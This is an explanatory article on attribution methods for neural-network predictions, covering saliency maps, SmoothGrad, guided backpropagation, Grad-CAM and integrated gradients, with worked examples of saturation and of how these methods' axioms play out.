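# Attribution methods: scoring the features and the concepts behind a single prediction

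## What an attribution method measures

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained machine-learning model and scores each input feature for its part in that prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and people who rely on a model may get them as a reason for its recommendation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where the scores could show a doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

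Attribution methods analyze a trained model, which is a function from inputs to outputs with fixed parameters. Anyone with a copy of the model can evaluate this function at any input, but for a modern network the formula is far too long to read.

### The model and its parts

A classifier takes an input and returns one number for each possible class, such as "zebra" or "lemon". Most work on attribution concerns classifiers that are neural networks, which compute in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An inner layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input.

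The last layer produces the logits, which are the raw scores for the classes. The softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explaining a logit and explaining a probability can give different results. With two classes and logits of 3 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.95, although its logit hasn't changed. Scores for a probability therefore mix evidence for one class with evidence against the others, so researchers often explain the logit instead.

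The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the output at a particular input, one for each input feature. A partial derivative of 2 means that a tiny increase in the feature raises the output by about twice as much. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. Training uses the same method to compute derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the input.

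*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) calls an explanation method local if it concerns a specific prediction and global if it identifies the features that matter across all samples. Attribution scores are local, but averaging them over a class or a dataset gives a global explanation. The average may mislead about any one case. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) raises this concern about misclassified images, since what matters most for a class may have had little to do with an individual mistake.

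### Sensitivity and contribution

A feature's "importance" can mean either its sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the feature changed slightly, or its contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the feature.

A linear model makes the difference easy to see. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses one that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second.

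| Investment | Amount | Weight (sensitivity) | Weight × amount (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100,000 dollars | 1.05 | 105,000 dollars |
| x2 | 1,000 dollars | 10 | 10,000 dollars |

An extra dollar invested in x2 returns almost ten times as much as one invested in x1. Yet x1 accounts for 105,000 of the 115,000 dollars that the model predicts. Which feature ranks first therefore depends on whether we measure the effect of an extra dollar or the contribution to the prediction, and both rankings are correct.

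The weight gives the sensitivity because it is the partial derivative of C, which is the same everywhere in a linear model. Weight times value gives the contribution because each feature appears in only one term of the sum, so the terms can be read off separately with nothing left over. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the two quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output. In a model of house prices, the sensitivity to floor area would be in dollars per square metre and the contribution of floor area in dollars.

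Contribution also needs a point of comparison, which sensitivity does not. The 105,000 dollars are due to x1 as compared with investing nothing. A baseline is a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as two empty accounts or an all-black image. Scores have completeness if they add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline:

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

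where a1 to an are the scores, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The investment scores pass, since 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 and the model predicts zero for two empty accounts. A different baseline would in general give different scores, even for the same model and the same input.

In a nonlinear model, the derivative varies from point to point, and multiplying it by the feature's value may not give the feature's contribution. Mamalakis and colleagues use the function Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The partial derivatives there are cos(0) = 1 for X1 and −sin(0) = 0 for X2, so the output is sensitive to X1 but not to very small changes in X2. Yet the whole output comes from the cosine term, so X2 contributes all of it.

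That last step assumes a baseline output of zero, which corresponds to a baseline input such as X1 = 0, X2 = π/2, where both terms vanish. If the baseline were (0, 0), it would be the same as the input, and there would be no difference in output to divide between the features. The two questions are still different, but "the contribution of X2" is an incomplete phrase until the baseline is specified.

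In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the two quantities differ even in examples not built to separate them. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and the network's forecasts were almost perfect. At 500 states of the system, they then scored every input variable for every output variable, giving 4,500 scores per method. The correlation between the gradient-type scores and the scores that weight the model's response by the input lay between −0.08 and 0.02.

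Part of the gap arises because two of the system's three variables take both positive and negative values, and multiplying a gradient by a negative input flips its sign. With the signs removed, the correlation rises to at most 0.35, which is still low. Higgs and colleagues also computed both kinds of score directly from the governing equations, without the network, and each set grouped with its counterpart from the network. A badly trained model therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. But the system has only three variables, so we can't assume the exact figures hold for an image classifier with a hundred thousand inputs.

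Whether to compute sensitivity or contribution depends on the purpose. Sensitivities are useful for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier get it wrong, as Ancona and colleagues note. Weather forecasters have long used the same derivative, called adjoint sensitivity, to trace how a forecast responds to small changes in its starting conditions. Contribution is usually better for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, because a feature to which the output is highly sensitive may have been nearly absent from the input.

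Inconsistent terminology makes these ideas harder to follow. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", but these labels are unrelated to whether a method explains one prediction or many. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "saliency" to mean contribution, while Higgs and colleagues use it for the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues have an axiom named "Sensitivity" that actually concerns contributions: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves "attribution" for methods that enforce completeness, which excludes plain gradients. The broader sense, in which any per-feature score for a single prediction counts as an attribution, is more convenient because people use gradients and complete scores for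 the same purposes and need to compare them.

### A function with two sufficient inputs

For a linear model there is little to argue about once the question and the baseline are settled. The disagreements between methods begin with functions that bend, and a very small one is enough to bring them out:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), for inputs of zero or more.

The second form shows that f is a tiny neural network with a single hidden ReLU unit. Its output grows with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1 as the sum increases further. Researchers call this saturation.

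The interesting input is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The output would also be 1 at (1, 0) or (0, 1), because either feature alone brings the sum up to the ceiling. Neither feature is necessary as long as the other is present. The output is 0 only at (0, 0), so on inputs of 0 and 1 the function is the logical "or".

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents a two-input network with this behaviour as a hard case for attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Ordinary image classifiers could behave this way too. A photograph of a bicycle usually shows two wheels, and a classifier might well reach a high logit for "bicycle" from either one.

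With (0, 0) as the baseline, completeness requires the scores for x1 and x2 at (1, 1) to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide that 1 between them. Giving each feature half seems fair, because they play identical roles. One could also argue that x1 should get 0, because the output would have been the same without it, or 1, because x1 alone would have been enough. Applying either of these last two answers to both features breaks completeness, because the scores then add up to 0 or 2. Every value of f is known, so the three answers differ only over what it means for an output to be due to a feature when causes overlap. Any attribution method implies some answer to that question, even if its designers never considered this case.

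### From pixels to concepts

An image classifier's attribution scores are usually displayed as a heat map with the same shape as the picture, typically with red for pixels that push the output up and blue for pixels that push it down. Suppose the map for a photograph of a St Bernard is red over the dog's head. The model evidently used something there, but the map doesn't show what, because it would look much the same whether the model used the shape of the muzzle, the texture of the fur, the brown-and-white colouring or the droop of the ears.

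Viewers tend to fill that gap with whatever seems sensible, which is risky. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that an explanation can make perfect sense to a scientist without matching the strategy the model follows. (The match between the scores and what the model computes is called faithfulness.) Fel and colleagues cite several user studies in which heat maps failed to give people a meaningful explanation, and they conclude that a usable explanation has to convey the "what" as well as the "where". In one of their examples, a network classified an orange as a lemon. Their analysis attributes the error to the texture of the peel, which the two fruits share, whereas a heat map could at best have marked the orange.

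We can find the "what" by cutting the network in two. The lower part, h, takes the input x and produces the activation a = h(x) at some chosen layer. The upper part, g, takes that activation and produces the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). In the small function above, the cut can go right after the ReLU, which gives h(x1, x2) = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and g(a) = 1 − a. In a real network, the cut can go after any layer, and the activation may have hundreds or thousands of entries.

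A single entry of an activation seldom has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations that stand for something a person can recognise, such as stripes or grass. Such a direction is a concept. It may come from example images that people have picked out, or from an algorithm that learns a whole dictionary of concepts from the activations themselves. With concept directions v1 to vk in hand, one writes the activation approximately as a weighted sum:

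a ≈ u1·v1 + u2·v2 + … + uk·vk

Each coefficient u1 to uk is the amount of one concept in this particular activation. Feeding the sum into g gives a function from the coefficients to the logit. An attribution method needs only a function and its inputs, and the formulas don't require those inputs to be pixels. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the scoring of concepts as attribution in the space of concepts.

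A concept can have a large coefficient and still contribute little to the prediction, so its coefficient is not its attribution score. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a picture of a St Bernard. The network may well register the grass, and a faithful description of its activation may need a "grass" concept with a large coefficient, even though the logit for "St Bernard" hardly depends on it. Someone who looked only at which concepts were present might wrongly conclude that the network uses grass to recognise the breed.

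Concept scores can also measure either sensitivity or contribution. Fel and colleagues list the plain gradient with respect to a coefficient, which measures how the logit would respond to slightly more grass. They also list scores that take the amount of grass into account. Using concept coefficients as the inputs adds a source of error, because the weighted sum only approximates the activation, and anything it leaves out cannot receive a score.

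Overlapping causes also make it hard to divide credit between concepts, just as they do between pixels. Suppose the score for "zebra" is g(u1, u2) = min(1, u1 + u2), where u1 is the amount of "stripes" in the activation and u2 is the amount of "mane". At (1, 1), either concept alone would have produced the same score.

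## Gradients at a single input

The methods in this section start from the partial derivatives of a logit with respect to the input features. Some methods rescale these derivatives, some average them over many copies of the input, and some change how the layers pass them back.

### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, but close to a particular image x0 it behaves almost linearly:

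S(x) ≈ S(x0) + w · (x − x0), where w = ∂S/∂x at x0

Here S is the logit of one class. The saliency map is the absolute value of w. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, which is often worthwhile for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. Brightening its pixels raises the "ball" logit if the ball is white on a dark background and lowers it if the ball is dark on a bright one, so the sign mostly reflects the ball's contrast with its background.

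Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Although they had trained their network only on class labels, they reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. So the large derivatives tend to lie on or near the object.

### Gradient times input

The saliency map measures sensitivity. To get something closer to a contribution, one can multiply each derivative by the feature's value:

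ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi

This takes one extra multiplication per feature and gives the exact contributions in the linear investment model. For a curved function, it gives an estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero, found by extending the tangent at x back to the origin and reading off the difference.

Gradient times input therefore has a built-in baseline of zero, whether or not zero means "absent". Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compares two digit classifiers that compute the same outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are the same, but gradient times input gives different maps. These maps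 look sharper than plain gradients, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since multiplying by an image with a crisp edge can put a crisp edge in the map.

### Saturation

The running function f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows a more serious fault. At (1, 1) the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so by the chain rule both partial derivatives of f are 0. The saliency map is therefore (0, 0). Gradient times input is also (0, 0), which violates completeness because the output is 1.

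| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Below the ceiling, gradient times input gives exactly the right scores. Once the sum passes 1, the scores drop abruptly to zero, even though there is more evidence for the output. The gradient is still correct, because at (1, 1) a tiny change in either feature does not change the output, but a zero derivative does not mean that the feature contributed nothing.

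The score can also jump when the output barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). When x rises to slightly above 10, the output is still almost zero, but x's gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to just over 10. The method assigns the offsetting −10 to the unit's constant term, which isn't a feature.

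Probabilities saturate too. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients, and at p = 0.999, p(1 − p) is about 0.001. This barely affects a heat map, because every pixel's score shrinks by the same factor and the display rescales them. Saturation in the hidden units is worse because it reduces some features' scores to near zero but not others'. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, is one method for addressing this.

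### Noisy gradients

Saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled. The network might really depend on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivatives may instead fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually altered an image in a random direction, by too little for a person to notice. The classifier labeled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal.

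Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, suggest why depth could cause this. They computed the derivatives of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network had one number as input, one number as output and 200 ReLUs per layer. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

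The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, and a route contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in a layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Each layer then halves the share of active routes that the two inputs have in common, so the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L for L layers. At 24 layers it is about 0.00000006. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. With batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values), it falls only as about 1/√L, or 0.1 at 100 layers.

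These results describe networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, but it is unclear how much remains in a trained classifier. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still lists shattering among the weaknesses of gradient-based maps.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

If the gradient at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be steadier. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

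SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σk ∂S/∂x at (x + εk), with each εk drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

This takes n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They compared maps for 200 images by eye and found the smoothed ones consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but a more coherent map isn't necessarily more faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings and still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes something the model has learned.

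SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. For the running function at (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, the sum x1 + x2 is 2, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √2 ≈ 0.14. To reach the slope, the sum has to fall below 1, which is about seven standard deviations away and has a chance of less than one in a trillion. In practice, 50 samples will all give a gradient of (0, 0).

Raising σ to 1 would put about 24% of the samples on the slope and give each feature an expected score of 0.24, only half of what completeness requires. About 29% of the samples would also contain a negative feature, which is outside the function's intended input range. The same problem occurs with photographs, where noise pushes some pixels beyond black or white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to such samples.

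VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean, which requires the same amount of computation. It gives high scores to features whose derivative is unstable around the input. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result doesn't depend on the gradient at x, only on higher derivatives. VarGrad therefore measures neither sensitivity nor contribution. In the investment model, for example, the gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere, so the variance is zero and VarGrad gives both investments a score of 0.

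Seo and colleagues also claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because their expansion contains the original gradient plus a series of higher-derivative terms and no separate smoothing term. I don't think that follows, because averaging a smooth function over Gaussian noise produces exactly such a series, in which the higher-derivative terms account for the smoothing.

### Guided backpropagation

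*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) proposed guided backpropagation to get cleaner pictures of what the units in a network respond to. The method takes one backward pass and differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU received the input z on the forward pass and receives the signal R from the layer above on the backward pass.

| Method | The ReLU passes R back if |
|---|---|
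| Ordinary gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolutional network (an earlier technique) | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |

Guided backpropagation removes much of the speckle by discarding negative signals, but its result is no longer the gradient of the function. In the running function, the ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so the backward signal reaching it is always −1. The method discards this signal and gives (0, 0) at every input, even at (0.2, 0.3), where the ordinary gradient works.

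For all inputs of zero or more, the same function can be written as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (1, 1), the first ReLU passes its signal of +1 and the second discards its signal of −1, so the scores become (1, 1). The two networks get opposite explanations even though they compute the same function on these inputs.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the classes "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals. The method also fails tests that randomise the network's weights.

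### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that shows one class and leaves out the others. They used an inner layer of a convolutional network, a type of image model whose layers produce feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of this kind, computes the gradient of the logit y with respect to every entry, and averages it over each feature map to get a weight:

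αk = (1/Z) · Σij ∂y/∂Akij

Akij is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values removed:

Lij = ReLU(Σk αk · Akij)

The final ReLU keeps only positions that count towards the class. Grad-CAM takes less computation than a saliency map because the backward pass can stop at the chosen layer. But the map is coarse, only 14 × 14 for the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. Boxes drawn from it had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients of the same network. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, so the result also has that method's faults.

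In some networks, only an average over positions and a linear map follow the last feature maps. The derivatives are then constants, nothing above the chosen layer can saturate, and the scores before the final ReLU add up to the logit minus its constant term. If there are nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the logit, the logit can saturate. Suppose a "wheel" feature map has the value 1 at each of a bicycle's two wheels, and the "bicycle" logit is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the map. The sum is 2, so every derivative is zero, αk is zero and the heat map is blank.

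### Logit gradients and the softmax

All these methods usually explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a logit can be almost anything without any change in the model's predictions. Take any differentiable function g of the input and add it to every logit. The probability of class i becomes

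exp(zi + g) / Σj exp(zj + g) = exp(g) · exp(zi) / (exp(g) · Σj exp(zj)) = exp(zi) / Σj exp(zj)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit is now ∇zi + ∇g, and g was arbitrary. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes this change to a VGG19 image classifier. Afterward, heat maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

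Nobody adds such a g to an ordinary classifier, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients still look sensible because a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and its gradient reflects this. They trained versions of an 18-layer network with penalties meant to improve or worsen that measure, then used each version's gradients to pick the pixels that the standard network needed least. Some versions had smoother gradients, and these picked the pixels more accurately than the standard network's own gradients did. This result casts doubt on treating a gradient map as a readout of one particular model, although the smoother gradients may simply contain less noise.

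They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation, or training with one of the helpful penalties, which lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% or 72.2%. A simpler remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, where g also cancels, or to explain the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities and reports that log probabilities gave much the same maps. For a plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two maps differ only in scale, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which is the same number across the whole map.

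Logits are sometimes a better choice than probabilities. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits. Gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its slope greatly.

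### Vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and uses attention layers to mix information between tokens. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds, using the same 1,000 images. One of its measures is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the exact outline of the object, which is 0.18 for a random map.

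| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Plain gradients score about a third lower on the standard transformer than on ResNet-50. Their maps are also less stable, with a measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly rising from 0.77 to 2.69. SmoothGrad degrades less on both measures. Grad-CAM does well on two of the transformers but badly on the one with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues found that the internal feature maps in that model varied much less across the image.

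These figures don't necessarily show how faithful a map is, because a classifier may use the background, and a faithful map should then fall partly outside the object. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the attention mechanism may not explain the whole difference.

Grad-CAM's formula also doesn't fully determine what to compute on transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places inside each transformer block that could stand in for the feature maps. The user must also choose a block and decide whether the weights come from the patch tokens or from the class token, an extra token that the standard model uses for its prediction. For ViT-B/16, these choices give well over 100 possible maps of the same prediction. Some highlight the object, some highlight the background, and some are nearly blank. The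 nearly blank maps come from the final block, where the patch tokens' gradients vanish because the output no longer depends on them.

Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their version or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method. Nishankar and colleagues state that they used the normalised input to the last block, so the 0.56 for ViT-B/16 applies to that version of Grad-CAM and could be quite different for another.

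## Methods that divide the output among the features

At (1, 1), the gradient of the running function gives both features a score of zero, even though together they raised the output from 0 to 1. The methods in this section compare the input with a baseline and try to divide the whole difference in output among the features. Integrated gradients does this by tracking how the output changes as the baseline gradually turns into the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass shares of the output backward through the network, one layer at a time.

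### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the baseline is a black image, this means brightening the photograph evenly from black to full strength and computing the gradient at every stage. A fraction t of the way along, the image is x′ + t(x − x′), and the score of feature i is

ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi dt, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′) and t running from 0 to 1

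The formula resembles gradient times input, but it replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the path, and the feature's raw value with its distance from the baseline.

For the running function with baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (t, t), and the output along it is min(1, 2t). Both partial derivatives are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two scores add up to the output of 1.

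In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

ai ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σk ∂f/∂xi at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Each point takes one backward pass. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the only point is the input itself, and the method reduces to gradient times input. For the running function, 10 steps give each feature 0.4 and 100 steps give 0.49, under the usual software convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists integrated gradients with too few steps alongside saliency maps as methods that miss important features because of saturation.

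Completeness provides a quick way to check whether the number of steps, m, is large enough. If the scores don't add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), m needs to be larger. The check covers only the total, so it misses errors in individual scores that cancel out.

### The axioms

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, every feature moves at the constant rate xi − x′i, so the output changes at the rate

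df/dt = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) = a1 + a2 + … + an.

The proof needs the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path. A ReLU network has kinks where they don't, but a path usually crosses a kink at a single point, which does not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, the function max(x1, x2) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The whole path lies on the kink, so the scores are undefined. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the maximum is coded. If the network computes it as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, the usual convention of setting ReLU's derivative at 0 to 0 gives (0, 1), and swapping x1 and x2 in the code gives (1, 0).

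Integrated gradients also satisfies Sundararajan and colleagues' "Sensitivity" axiom. If only one feature differs from the baseline, it gets the whole difference in output, because the factor xi − x′i is zero for all the others.

Their other main axiom is implementation invariance, which says that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same scores, even if they compute it differently. Training can find different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it finds. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only derivatives of the function. The axiom suits the study of how the output depends on the input, but is less suited to the study of the network's internal mechanism, since two networks may compute the same output in different ways.

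### Is integrated gradients the only choice?

Other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. For the function in the running example, raising x1 first and then x2 gives (1, 0), because x1 brings the sum up to the ceiling before x2 changes. The opposite order gives (0, 1). Averaging the scores over all orders gives the Shapley values, which are (0.5, 0.5) here.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and what is often called the dummy axiom. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. The dummy axiom means that any feature the function ignores gets a score of zero. They then claimed that the straight path is the only path that always gives equal scores to features with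 identical roles and values.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can go down as well as up, so negative scores have to be possible, and the theorem does not apply.

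Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. For the running function, one such path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), then to (0, 1) and finally (1, 1). The output rises by 1 on each of the two moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which change only x2, and falls by 1 on the move from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which changes only x1. The scores are therefore (−1, 2). They add up to 1 and the method satisfies all four properties, but x1 gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

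Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such paths with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. Any method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must be a weighted average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They prove this for smooth functions and extend it to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along kinks.

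That still leaves many averages, including the Shapley values. The second claim doesn't hold as stated either, because other single paths also treat identical features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix it by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients is then the only method that satisfies the conditions using a single path that never doubles back.

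A single path is preferred partly because it takes less computation, but a different choice can change the scores considerably. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other. The straight path also makes the scores for this function unstable, since all the credit goes to x1 at (1, 1.01) but to x2 at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that when a network contains ReLUs or maxima, there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input.

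### Saturation along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path to capture the stretch where the output rises. In the running example, the average captures only that stretch, because the gradient is zero everywhere else. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested whether the same is true of image classifiers. For 2,500 photographs, they found the point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total change. They computed separate scores for the parts of the path before and after that point.

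| Network | Point where 90% of the change is complete | Size of late scores ÷ size of early scores | Removal measure, whole path | Removal measure, early part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

The late part of the path accounts for only 10% of the change in the logit, but its vector of scores is about twice as long as the early part's. The finished map therefore resembles the late scores more than the early ones. For Inception-v3, the map's cosine similarity is 0.88 with the late scores and 0.63 with the early ones, where 1 means that two maps have the same pattern.

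Scores can be large while adding up to almost nothing if positive and negative ones cancel. Adding two terms to the running function shows how:

k(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) + x1 − x2

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the new terms cancel, so the output again rises to 1 by the midpoint and then stays flat. But the gradient is (2, 0) in the first half and (1, −1) in the second, so the two halves contribute scores of (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), for a total of (1.5, −0.5). The second half contributes nonzero scores despite the flat output because the features' effects balance only in the direction of the path.

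Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the scores from the early part. To compare the two versions, they removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. As the last two columns of the table show, the early scores alone improved this measure by 11 to 17%. They also changed 5 to 16% less under a small random disturbance to the image.

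These results suggest that much, but not necessarily all, of what the flat stretch adds is noise. In the example above, keeping only the first half gives x2 a score of 0. But setting x2 to zero at (1, 1) would raise the output from 1 to 2, so x2 lowers the output, and only the discarded half reflected that effect.

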